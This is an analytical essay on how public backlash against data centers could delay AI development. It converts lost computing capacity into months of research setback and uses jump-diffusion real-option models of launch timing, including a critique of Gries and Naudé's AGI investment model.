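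Anthropic's planned IPO made it more exposed to the timing of the market fall. Possible buyers questioned whether it could list in November as planned, and pressed for a valuation below the $1.5 trillion under discussion. The company has told investors that it could spend up to $895.4 billion on computing in the coming years. If a weak market delayed or reduced its share sale, it would need to find more of that money elsewhere.

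Newcomer reported that almost all respondents to a poll at an AI conference in mid-November were still hopeful about Anthropic's listing, although 80% thought the industry was in a bubble. Many of the respondents run or invest in AI companies, so they are not typical of the fund managers Anthropic needs to persuade.

Google announced a $17 billion data center in Wyoming on the day of the market fall. It must have planned the project long before, but it could have postponed the announcement. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every large cloud company was now considering sites abroad. She described this as a hedge and announced no cut in spending.

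*US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026) reports that Nvidia was turning toward refitting small existing buildings. Refitting could avoid some disputes over new construction, but a small building can't replace a campus designed to train the largest models on one site.

A budget cut could come later. Large companies usually announce their spending for the year when they report annual results, mostly in late January and February. A company that spends less in 2027 may not cite public opposition, since rising interest rates and disappointing revenue would also be reasons to cut. Neoclouds may have less choice, because one that can't borrow at an affordable rate will have to build less whatever its customers want. Microsoft is already tightening its oversight of some projects from Nebius and two similar companies, according to The Straits Times.

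## From delayed construction to slower AI research

The construction delays that analysts expect from public opposition would probably set AI research back by a month or two at most. If opposition removed 40% of new computing capacity, which nobody forecasts, the delay would be nearly seven months. The actual delay depends on how much computing power developers need to keep improving their models and how they use what they still have.

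### Converting lost capacity into months

When capacity grows exponentially, a missing share of it is equivalent to a delay. Suppose capacity doubles every D months and a share s of it is missing. The rest must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) to reach the level it would otherwise have had, so the setback is

D × log2(1/(1 − s)) months.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it doubles roughly every nine months. If half the capacity is missing, the setback is one doubling time, or about nine months.

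| Case | Missing share | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| Local moratoriums and New York's pause: 2.3 of the 38 GW due in 2027 | 6% | 0.8 months |
| Long state pauses: 170 GW instead of 177 GW at the end of 2029 | 4% | 0.5 months |
| Loss of all expected capacity that still needs approval | 16% | 2.3 months |
| Severe case | 40% | 6.6 months |

The 2.3 GW figure comes from SemiAnalysis, as reported by Tom's Hardware. The 4% and 16% come from Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). In its long-pause case, Rystad assumes that a new Texas pause and others last a year beyond September 2027, but it still expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030. The severe case is close to 41%, the share of planned capacity in states whose governors have promised or imposed a pause, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could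 Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. All of that capacity would be lost only if those states also stopped projects that already have permits.

The 0.8 months is probably too high as a measure of lost computing, because existing data centers keep running. About 65 GW was already operating in late 2026, so 2.3 GW would be about 2% of the total at the end of 2027, and the setback would be about nine days. But new buildings hold the newest chips, which matter more for research per gigawatt than older ones.

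The half-month in Rystad's case may be too low. Rystad's figures measure electrical power, which grows more slowly than computing because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Rystad expects developers to add 49 GW in 2029 and 2030 together, and at that pace 7 GW takes 3.4 months to build. SemiAnalysis expects 84 GW in 2030 alone, and at that pace 7 GW would take one month. The conversion from gigawatts to months therefore depends considerably on how fast the industry is growing when the shortage comes.

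### How far progress depends on computing power

The conversion also assumes that AI improves in step with computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive this from a simple model. They measure AI by its "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The argument has three steps:

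1. A model's time horizon depends on the computing used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental computing keeps growing.
3. Time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the growth of one must be proportional to the growth of the other.

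If the growth rate of computing halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too. A one-time shortage delays AI by about as many months as it delays computing. To model a lasting slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecast, in which computing grows more slowly after about 2028. In that scenario, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

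The relationship held fairly well in a test on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. Models within each family differ in how much computing power was used to train them but share the same algorithms, so the test provides little evidence about the second step.

Other estimates give algorithms a larger independent role. Epoch AI calculates that developers need about one-sixth as much training computing each year to reach the same capability, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that puts many benchmarks on a single scale. It also estimates that computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Together these estimates imply a 30-fold yearly gain, and computing accounts for slightly less than half of it on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill and colleagues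 estimate that algorithms improve only 3.5-fold a year, which would raise computing's share to 56%. On either estimate, if training runs stopped growing but algorithms kept improving as before, AI would advance at about half its current speed.

Recent progress has depended even less on larger training runs. Epoch AI finds that its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in new computing capacity slowed over much of the same period. The two trends are only loosely comparable, because the leading developers were expanding faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI estimates, for instance, that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold each year.

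Evidence from inside a developer is more direct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Its best guess was that AI was doing more of the research. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the speedup could be from 1.3-fold to threefold and may apply only to tasks that are easy to grade.

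This evidence is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, which assumes that AI researchers can't relieve a shortage of computing. Computing still matters, though, because AI systems that do research and the experiments they design both run on chips. It also accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

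How much construction delays would slow AI research depends mainly on whether the research could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find still better algorithms, but each new idea may be harder to find than the last. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), this process sustains itself if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, with human labor and training computing held fixed. The paper calculates that each one-point gain in capability on Epoch AI's index would therefore have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising.

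At 9%, research still needs growing outside inputs, so a long construction slowdown would eventually slow progress. Above 15%, a moratorium on new data centers could come too late to stop progress from accelerating on the chips already installed. The 9% estimate is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues stress how uncertain their data and model are.

### What developers can do about a shortage

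A developer can choose which of its activities loses computing. Suppose it divides its computing equally between research and customers and loses 6% of the total. If customers bear the whole loss, they get 12% less and research loses nothing. If the developer protects its customers, as MacCarthy and Klaus expect, research loses 12% of its computing and the setback doubles to about 1.7 months.

The leading developers could also outbid other users for computing. If the world's AI computing shrank by 5%, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would need to raise their combined share only from about 25% to about 26% to keep the same amount. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb much of the rest within a few years, which would leave less to take from others. Customers' demand also appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI, which makes it more expensive to reserve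 chips for research.

Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that on-site generation will supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Developers typically plan to start their own generators in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections often slip toward 2030. But only 3% of the data centers due in 2026 were planned to run entirely on their own power, according to Latitude Media.

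On-site power helps developers much less with political opposition than with a crowded grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in June that Texas had made it easier to get permits for on-site gas plants. Three months later, the governor's permit freeze covered those plants too. Rystad Energy expects a new Texas pause to affect most of the same projects, because air permits take longer to get than the roughly two months before the new governor takes office.

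Moving data centers abroad has more potential, at least in theory. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) modeled data center sites across 149 countries, with computing jobs sent over fiber-optic cables to wherever electricity is plentiful. They project that without relocation, 10% to 15% of data centers worldwide will still be waiting for a grid connection in 2030. Relocation could bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity online, mainly in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula.

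This is an upper limit on what relocation could achieve. The model accounts for energy, water, land, fiber and financing risk, but Qu and colleagues don't list local opposition among its constraints, and such opposition has already halted Google's construction at two Finnish sites. The model also optimizes the whole world's construction at once, whereas a company that loses a permit in Ohio has to find land, power and a builder in another country. Research is among the easier kinds of work to move, because training can be done farther from users than services that must answer them instantly.

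Better algorithms can replace some of the missing chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model despite American limits on chip exports. According to Epoch AI, the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would be a little over a day on a cluster of 100,000 such chips. That figure excludes earlier experiments. Epoch AI also notes that some of the most valuable advances help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made large training runs 10 to 50 times more efficient, while some other improvements showed little benefit in small models. Researchers with too little computing power might therefore overlook the ideas that would help them most.

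### Where a shortage would cost more

Lost revenue can prolong a temporary shortage. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt from its models. At $20 billion per gigawatt, leaving 2.3 GW unbuilt for a year would cost developers $46 billion in revenue, if all of it would have served customers at that rate. Some of that money would have paid for the next data centers. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in their model, in which revenue from better AI can pay for more computing and relieve a bottleneck.

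The large technology companies have less spare cash to cover such a loss than they used to. In *AI data centers*, Epoch AI said in June 2026 that it expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

National averages can also hide the loss of one important site. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center had the computing power of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, later reached about 700,000. Only a few campuses are this large, so a developer that has planned its biggest training run around one of them can't easily substitute several small ones. Knuhtsen and colleagues forecast that Project Jupiter will slip by about two years, which is much longer than any delay in the table above.

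A developer could repeat a past training run at a site smaller than New Carlisle. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so New Carlisle's chips, running at 40% of that speed, would finish the same run in about three weeks. A site with a quarter as many chips would need about 12 weeks. A construction delay would do more harm to a developer that wanted to train a far larger model or run thousands of experiments at once.

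### Whether delays hand the lead to China

Opponents of moratoriums often argue that any American delay helps China. According to an opinion article on Freedom Bunker, China's data center capacity should grow from 32 GW at the end of 2025 to more than 60 GW by 2030, and a 100-megawatt facility takes less than a year to build there, compared with about two years in the United States. The article adds that China installed 430 GW of wind and solar power and 78 GW of coal power in 2025, so electricity supply is unlikely to limit this growth. It concedes that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 and China only about 10%, but argues that the rate of new construction matters more than the existing stock.

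The United States is also expected to build faster than China. China's data center capacity should grow by a little over 20 GW between the end of 2026 and 2030, while Rystad expects the United States to add 121 GW from 2027 through 2030. If opposition stopped 40% of the American construction, about 73 GW would remain, more than three times China's increase. The comparison is rough because the two totals may count different kinds of data centers. The American share of newly acquired AI computing power also rose, to 78% in the first half of 2026.

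The main constraint on China's AI development is its supply of advanced chips, which American export controls restrict. A moratorium on data center construction in Ohio doesn't give Chinese companies more chips. American companies that build in Canada or the Gulf states instead would also keep control of the computing power they move there.

The United States has a much narrower lead in models than in chips, so the lead in models is the better reason to worry about delay. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese developers lost no time, a setback of 0.8 months would erase about a ninth of that lead, and the severe case would erase almost all of it. They would probably lose some time, though, because they learn from American research and models. Formal models of races between developers include such responses.

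A national moratorium would threaten the American lead far more than the state pauses would. If the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez stopped all growth in American computing for a year, it would set the United States back 12 months. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without equivalent safety and environmental laws, making it harder for American companies to build abroad instead.

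## A backlash as a downward jump in the value of a project

A backlash can delay a project by months and also reduce its total profits. Investors who fear a backlash will pay less for the project before anything has happened. Economists model this risk as a sudden fall in value that has some chance of happening each year. If a backlash happens once every five years on average and removes 30% of a project's value each time, a typical project may be worth only half as much from the start. The developer may then launch earlier or later than it otherwise would, depending mainly on whether launching protects the project from further losses.

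### Drift, fluctuation and jumps

Suppose a company could launch an AI system today, and let V be the present value of the profits it would then expect. V changes in three ways. It drifts upward as the market for AI grows. It fluctuates from day to day with news about costs, customers and competitors, most of which matters little on its own. Occasionally it jumps, for example when a government bans a product or customers leave after a scandal. In symbols,

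dV/V = α dt + σ dW − φ dN

The left side is the proportional change in V over a very short time, dt. The drift, α, is V's average yearly growth while no backlash occurs. The volatility, σ, is the size of ordinary fluctuations over a year, and dW is the random term that pushes V up or down. N is the number of backlashes so far. Backlashes occur at an average hazard rate of λ a year, and each one removes a share φ of V.

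With λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.3, backlashes occur once every five years on average, and each removes 30% of the project's value. Because their timing is random, the chance of at least one within five years is 63%, and the chance of none in ten years is 14%. Ignoring growth, two backlashes leave 49% of the value, because the second removes 30% of what the first left.

Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, combined fluctuations and jumps in this way to price stock options. Real share prices made far too many large moves to fit the standard theory, in which a price could move only slightly in a short time. If σ is 0.3, ordinary fluctuations are about 2% on a typical trading day, so they would practically never produce a 30% fall in one day. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under uncertainty*, applied the same mathematics to business investment.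 Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, later applied it to AGI, with jumps in both directions.

### The value of waiting

A developer that could launch a system today can usually launch it next year instead. It therefore holds a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an irreversible investment now or later. Let I be the cost of launching, counting only spending that the developer can't recover, such as marketing or a data center with no other use.

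Business students learn to invest as soon as a project's value, V, exceeds its cost, I. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, showed that this is usually too early, because a company that invests gives up the chance to see whether V rises or falls. Under ordinary assumptions, it should wait until V is twice I.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and then building only if the price has risen is worth $386. The company should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

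If a backlash would make the bad outcome worse, so that the price falls to $10 instead of $50, building now is worth only $100. Waiting is still worth $386, because a company that waits will not build in the bad case. A danger that harms only companies that have already built is therefore a strong reason to wait.

### Deriving the launch threshold

The launch threshold, V*, is the project value at which launching becomes better than waiting. To find it, let F(V) be the value of the right to launch. While the developer waits, this right earns no profits, so an investor who requires a yearly return of r will hold it only if its expected growth is r a year. Drift, fluctuations and jumps all contribute to that growth:

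rF = αVF′ + ½σ²V²F″ − λ[F(V) − F((1 − φ)V)]

Here F′ is how much F rises when V rises by one dollar, and F″ is the rate at which F′ changes. The last term is the expected loss from backlashes, which occur λ times a year and reduce V to (1 − φ)V.

A function of the form F = AV^β, where A and β are constants, solves this equation if

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − (r + λ) + λ(1 − φ)^β = 0

Two conditions at the threshold determine the rest. The right to launch must be worth exactly what launching pays, so AV*^β = V* − I. The two sides must also rise at the same rate as V rises, since otherwise the developer would do better to launch slightly earlier or later. That gives βAV*^(β−1) = 1. Combining the conditions gives

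V* = βI/(β − 1)

A larger β brings the threshold closer to the investment cost I. The threshold is 2I when β = 2 and 1.5I when β = 3. The equation has exactly one solution above 1 if V's average growth after expected losses, α − λφ, is less than r. In *Analytical solution to an investment problem under uncertainties with shocks*, Nunes and Pimentel (2018) prove a more general version in which the cost of investing can also jump.

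The formula is this simple only because the jumps are downward. Nunes, Pimentel and Prior (2019) explain in *Study of the Particular Solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equation* that a downward jump always moves a waiting company away from the threshold, so the company can reach it only through gradual growth. An upward jump could carry V straight past the threshold, which would make the equation much harder to solve.

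### A worked example

Suppose r = 0.10, α = 0.04 and σ = 0.3. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real AI project. Without backlashes, β is 1.55 and the threshold is 2.83I. With λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.3, β rises to 2.21 and the threshold falls to 1.83I.

The risk of a backlash makes the developer willing to launch at a lower project value because waiting is less attractive. Backlashes reduce V by an average of 6% a year (λφ), so V shrinks by an average of 2% a year instead of growing by 4%.

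McDonald and Siegel found the same effect in the case where a jump destroys the whole project. If φ = 1, the last term of the equation for β disappears and λ is added to r. A developer whose project faces destruction at a rate of λ a year should therefore behave like one that faces no such risk but discounts future profits more heavily.

The hazard also lowers V. A launched project that earns 1 a year, growing by 4% a year, is worth 1/(r − α), or 16.7, without the hazard and 1/(r − α + λφ), or 8.3, with it. The project loses half its value before any backlash occurs because investors know that one may come. If a backlash then strikes, the value falls by another 30%, to 5.8.

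The threshold V* doesn't show whether the developer will launch earlier or later, since the same profits are now worth less. The yearly profit at which launching becomes worthwhile is a better guide. It equals V* divided by the value of receiving 1 a year in profit.

| When a backlash can strike | Launch threshold, V* | Value of 1 a year in profit | Yearly profit that triggers launch |
|---|---|---|---|
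| Never | 2.83I | 16.7 | 0.170I |
| Only before launch | 1.83I | 16.7 | 0.110I |
| Only after launch | 2.83I | 8.3 | 0.339I |
| Before and after launch | 1.83I | 8.3 | 0.219I |

If launching costs $10 billion and there is no danger of a backlash, the developer should wait until the project would make a profit of $1.7 billion a year. That threshold falls to $1.1 billion if a backlash threatens only unlaunched projects, and rises to $3.4 billion if it threatens only launched ones.

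### Why fear can hasten or delay a launch

Some forms of backlash mostly threaten projects that have not started. For example, the pause promised in Texas would probably spare data centers that already have permits. Boycotts and lawsuits over harm instead threaten products that people already use, and a developer can avoid this kind of backlash by waiting.

If the hazard is the same before and after launch, the developer requires about 29% more profit before launching than it would without any hazard. The hazard makes waiting less valuable, but it reduces the value of a launched project even more. The prospect of a backlash leads to an earlier launch only if launching makes the project much safer. In the example, with a hazard of 0.2 before launch, the required profit falls below 0.170I only if the hazard after launch is less than about 0.11.

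Pindyck found a similar pattern when prices grow more slowly, which affects a project in much the same way as regular expected losses. In one example, cutting expected price growth by four percentage points lowered the project value at which a company should invest. But it raised the price at which the company should invest from 23.8 to 29.2, because each unit of output would earn less in later years.

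When the hazard of a backlash lowers the profit required for launch, it can speed up the projects closest to launch but reduce the number of others that ever launch. Suppose a backlash can strike only before launch. A developer whose product would already earn 0.14I a year launches at once, whereas without the hazard it would have waited until the product would earn 0.170I. A developer whose product would earn only 0.08I has to wait in either case, and backlashes may shrink its market in the meantime. Its chance of ever reaching the required profit is about 65%, compared with 92% without the hazard.

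The hazard can also make research much harder to fund. Consider a product that would earn 0.06I a year if its developer launched it now. Without the hazard, V would equal I, and the right to launch now or later would be worth 0.37I. If a backlash can strike both before and after launch, that right is worth about 0.05I, a loss of 87%. The same hazard halves the value of a launched product. Investors in a company that has research but no product should therefore be much more sensitive to the risk of a backlash than investors in one with established profits.

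### Jumps that leave average growth unchanged

The backlashes in the example lower V's average growth and make V less predictable. Merton's equation isolates the second effect by adding the expected loss from jumps to the drift. In the example, this raises α from 0.04 to 0.10, so V grows faster between backlashes, but its average growth is still 4% a year.

With this change, β falls to 1.49 and V* rises to 3.02I, above the 2.83I for a project without jumps. Unpredictability by itself makes waiting more valuable, because a developer that has not launched can still decide not to spend I. Nunes and Pimentel prove more generally, for jumps of a fixed size, that more frequent or larger jumps raise the threshold if average growth stays the same.

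The suddenness of the losses makes little difference to this result. If there were no jumps, but ordinary fluctuations were large enough to produce the same total variance, the threshold would be 3.01I, almost the same.

The increase in required profit in the original example can be split in the same way. If V lost 6% a year smoothly, the threshold would be 1.73I and the profit that triggers launch would be 0.207I. If the loss came as random jumps instead, these figures would be 1.83I and 0.219I. About three-quarters of the increase in required profit, from 0.170I to 0.219I, therefore comes from lower average growth, and the rest from unpredictability.

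Two results in this literature also seem to conflict because they treat average growth differently. Merton showed that the possibility of a company's complete ruin makes an option to buy its shares more valuable, while McDonald and Siegel found that the possibility of ruin makes the right to invest in a project less valuable. Merton assumes that the share price grows faster before any ruin to make up for the risk, but McDonald and Siegel assume no faster growth in the project's value. Their assumption fits an AI backlash better, since the risk of a backlash doesn't make a product's profits grow faster in years without one.

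### What the model leaves out

The equation for V assumes that backlashes arrive at the same rate whatever the developer does, but the launch itself may provoke one. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) notes that economists commonly make a similar assumption about breakthroughs, which arrive at random and independently of a project's cash flow. Its own model makes breakthroughs endogenous instead.

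To include such a link in the example, suppose launching has a 50% chance of provoking a backlash that immediately cuts V by 30%, and there is no other hazard. The developer then expects to keep 85% of V, so the profit it waits for before launching rises from 0.170I to 0.200I. But it counts only its own losses. If a scandal over one product would also hurt every other AI company, the developer will still launch too early from the industry's point of view.

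Backlashes may also come in clusters, as when a scandal leads to hearings and the hearings lead to new laws. Huang and Oosterlee (2026), in *An Analytic COS Method for Compound Option Valuation*, examined clustered jumps in a drug development example. A company can pay 58.37 after five years to begin clinical testing, and another 197.22 after nine years to sell the drug. Without jumps, this opportunity is worth 15.44. Jumps during testing, mostly downward and averaging 0.3 a year, reduce the value to 7.70. If the same expected number of jumps tends to come in clusters, the value is 7.86.

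Clustering made almost no difference, and raised the project's value slightly, because it also produces longer quiet periods. But the clustering in this example was mild. Each jump raised the hazard rate from about 0.27 to 0.47, and the increase lasted half a year on average. A political backlash might raise the chance of further restrictions by more, and for longer.

Huang and Oosterlee also studied a project with five payments, in which jumps could occur only in the last year. The risk of bad news at the end tended to raise the project value the company required before making the earlier payments. By the same reasoning, a backlash expected only when AGI is ready for deployment could discourage spending on research years earlier.

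The model also makes every loss permanent. After a 30% loss, V resumes its growth from the lower level, and at 4% a year it takes about nine years without another backlash to return to its earlier value. Some real losses are much shorter, such as OpenAI's four weeks without Italian users. If a product's profits fell by 30% for two years and then returned to their old path, the project would lose only about 3.4% of its value. An analyst who treated that loss as permanent would set φ almost nine times too high. Economists can model recovery with a process that tends to return to a normal level, as Pindyck does for commodity prices, but they then usually have to compute the threshold numerically.

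A developer in the model can't close a project after launching it, but a real developer could shut down an unpopular product and sell or reuse its chips. That would limit its losses, so it could launch at a lower profit. The threshold would also be harder to calculate, because a downward jump can take a project's value straight past the level at which its owner would choose to close it.

Closing and reopening a project can be expensive, so it can make sense to delay either one when prices may change again. Pindyck describes research by Brennan and Schwartz on copper mines, whose owners kept some unprofitable mines open when prices were low and left others closed after prices had recovered. Similarly, AI companies might keep an unpopular product running for a while, but once they had closed it, they might not bring it back as soon as public opinion improved.

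A developer can also launch in stages and learn from each one. Pindyck discusses a model by Roberts and Weitzman in which a company learns what a finished project will be worth by completing its early stages. Those stages can be worth paying for even if the project as a whole looks unprofitable, because the company can stop if the early results are bad. An AI developer could release a product in one country to see how people react. Such a test would be less useful if a scandal in the first country led others to ban the product.

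Finally, the example takes the required return, r, as given. In the theory without jumps, an investor can combine an option with the underlying shares so that their risks cancel, which determines the option's price without estimating r. Merton showed that no such combination removes the risk of jumps of varying size. This matters less if a jump affects a single company, because investors can spread their money over many others. Naik and Lee, in *General Equilibrium Pricing of Options on the Market Portfolio with Discontinuous Returns*, consider jumps in the market as a whole, where spreading money doesn't help. A backlash against AI could be closer to their case, since AI companies make up so much of the stock market. Investors would then probably require a higher return, which would reduce V further.

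### Estimating the hazard rate and the size of the loss

To apply the model, an analyst needs values for λ and φ. An error in their product, λφ, which is the average share of value lost each year, is usually more serious than an error in how that loss divides between frequency and size. In the example, λφ is 6%. If it stayed at 6% but backlashes came three times as often and took only 10% of the project's value each time, the profit that triggers launch would be 0.211I instead of 0.219I. If backlashes came about once every 17 years and destroyed the whole project, the trigger would be 0.247I.

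The simplest estimate of λ is the number of past backlashes divided by the number of years observed. If an analyst counts the market fall of November 2026 as the only large backlash in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the estimate is 0.25 a year. But with only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one backlash in 160 years to 1.4 a year. Over that interval, if φ is 0.3 and λ is the same before and after launch, the profit that triggers launch ranges from 0.17I to 0.59I.

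A single market fall is no better as a measure of φ, because a company's share price reflects all its businesses. The loss on its AI projects may be much larger than the fall in its share price. If AI makes up 40% of a company's value and its other businesses are unaffected, a 9% fall in the share price means a 22.5% loss on AI.

Share prices can also fall because investors expect more backlashes, even if no project has yet lost any profit. With φ = 0.3, an increase in λ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the value of a project earning 1 a year by 25%, from 11.1 to 8.3. An analyst can't tell from the price alone whether a backlash has destroyed a quarter of future profits or whether investors now think that backlashes will be twice as frequent. The analyst could find out only from later profits and events.

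Local disputes over data centers provide many more events. Researchers could follow several hundred planned sites, count how many are refused or put under a moratorium each year, and divide by the number of sites at risk, though they would have to leave out speculative sites. They could then estimate φ from the length of each delay. With the r and α of the example, a one-year delay reduces a project's value by about 6% and a two-year delay by about 11%, before any extra construction costs. A good estimate for individual sites would be little help in estimating the chance of a national ban, which would affect all of them together.

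In *Optimizing Venture Capital Investments in a Jump Diffusion Model*, Bayraktar and Egami suggest using the track records of venture capital funds to estimate how often the value of a young company jumps and by how much. Their model concerns upward jumps after technological breakthroughs, which investors recognize when a company raises more money. Downward jumps would be harder to find in the same records, because a company that has just lost much of its value may avoid raising money until it recovers.

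Analysts could also compare the prices of insurance against moderate and extreme falls in AI shares to help separate λ from φ. The risk of rare but very large losses mainly raises the price of insurance against extreme falls, while the risk of frequent small losses has more effect on the price of insurance against moderate ones. But insurers charge extra for bearing the risk, so the resulting λ would probably be too high. It would also include every other cause of a crash, such as disappointing revenue or a war over Taiwan.

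The only long records of large backlashes come from earlier technologies. Researchers could use the records on nuclear power and genetically modified crops to judge how large φ might be. To estimate λ, they would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to their outcomes, including the many that met little resistance.

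## The Gries and Naudé model of AGI investment, and models with rival developers

A company that wants to build AGI must pay for years of research before it has anything to launch, and it usually has rivals. Gries and Naudé model the research years, in which breakthroughs raise the profit the company could earn and backlashes lower it. In their model, frequent backlashes can lengthen the expected wait for AGI without limit. But several of their formulas contain errors, and no data support their conclusion that most private companies can't afford to attempt AGI. Newer models, which add rivals, suggest that a backlash slows a race mainly by reducing the reward for being ahead, and that slowing a single developer achieves little.

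### How the model works

Gries and Naudé follow one company through four steps:

1. The company spends C a year on research. With interest at a rate of r, its total spending after T years is I = C(e^(rT) − 1)/r.
2. At any time it could stop researching and launch what it has, which would earn a profit of Y a year. Y changes only through breakthroughs and backlashes. They occur λ₁ times a year on average, and each is a breakthrough with probability p or a backlash with probability q.
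3. After the launch, a second series of good and bad events, λ₂ a year on average, changes the company's actual profit. A complementary technology might raise it, and a consumer revolt or a recession might lower it.
4. The company launches when Y reaches a threshold, Y*.

The threshold has the same form as the real-option threshold V*, but expressed as a yearly profit instead of a project value:

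Y* = β/(β − 1) × (r − m) × I

Here m is the average yearly growth that events after launch add to profit. It is negative if backlashes outweigh good news.

Backlashes in this model include high costs, unmet expectations and new regulation as well as public fear of AI. The AI winters, the paper's main historical examples, came mostly from disappointing results. A high q can therefore mean that research is going badly, even if there is no public opposition.

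The calculation is easiest in natural logarithms, because successive changes then add up. A step of +0.3 raises profit by 35%, and a step of −0.2 lowers it by 18%. If the average breakthrough is 1/η₁ and the average backlash is 1/η₂, the average change in a year is

ū = λ₁(p/η₁ − q/η₂)

If ū is positive, the company can expect to reach any fixed threshold in a finite time. If ū is zero, it will get there eventually, but the average wait is infinite because some waits are extremely long. If ū is negative, it may never get there.

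### How long a tenfold rise in profit would take

Suppose one event occurs a year, the average breakthrough is 0.3 and the average backlash is 0.2. The company will launch when its potential profit has grown tenfold, which raises the logarithm of that profit by ln 10, or about 2.30.

Profit passes the threshold through a breakthrough, so it usually lands some way above it. The model gives breakthroughs an exponential distribution, for which the average overshoot equals the average breakthrough, 0.3. The total climb therefore averages 2.60. By Wald's identity, a standard result in probability theory, the average climb equals the average yearly change times the average number of years. Hence

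E(T) = (ln 10 + 1/η₁)/ū

| Share of events that are backlashes | Average yearly change, ū | Expected wait | Chance of ever launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.10 | 26 years | 100% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 52 years | 100% |
| 60% | 0 | Unbounded | 100% |
| 70% | −0.05 | Unbounded | 11% |

Raising the share of events that are backlashes from 40% to 50% doubles the wait before launch. This share matters more than the number of backlashes. If it stays at 40% but both kinds of event become twice as frequent, the company faces twice as many backlashes a year but launches in half the time, after 13 years on average.

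The wait can differ widely from these averages, with a standard deviation of about 19 years in the 26-year case. Research can still have value even when the expected wait is unbounded. With 60% backlashes, the average profit across many such projects would still grow by about 7% a year, because a few very successful projects would more than make up for the rest. An investor who could fund many of them might therefore do well, even though a typical project made no progress.

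The threshold is fixed in the table but rises in the paper, because I includes all research spending to date. At 5% interest, I eventually grows by about 5% a year even if C stays the same, so potential profit has to grow faster than that to catch up. The expected wait then becomes unbounded when 50% of events are backlashes, instead of 60% with a fixed threshold.

But a rational company shouldn't let past spending affect its launch date, because it can't recover that money by waiting. The paper's threshold would make sense if the company had borrowed the money and could escape the debt by never launching. Otherwise, the company should consider the spending still to come. Launching ends its research spending, so expensive research is a reason to launch sooner, whereas in the paper it delays the launch.

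### Errors in the formulas

Gries and Naudé calculate the expected wait with a different formula, from work on processes that both fluctuate continuously and jump. It requires a solution larger than η₁ to an equation that describes the process. Without continuous fluctuation, that equation has only two solutions, 0 and qη₁ − pη₂, and neither is larger than η₁. The mistake is easy to repair because, as continuous fluctuation shrinks toward zero, the missing solution grows without limit and the formula turns into the simpler one above.

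The launch threshold has a related problem. The paper values the project after each breakthrough as if the company were still waiting to launch, but a large breakthrough can raise profit above the threshold, which triggers the launch. For a fixed launch cost and an average breakthrough of 0.3, the correct threshold is 30% lower than the paper's.

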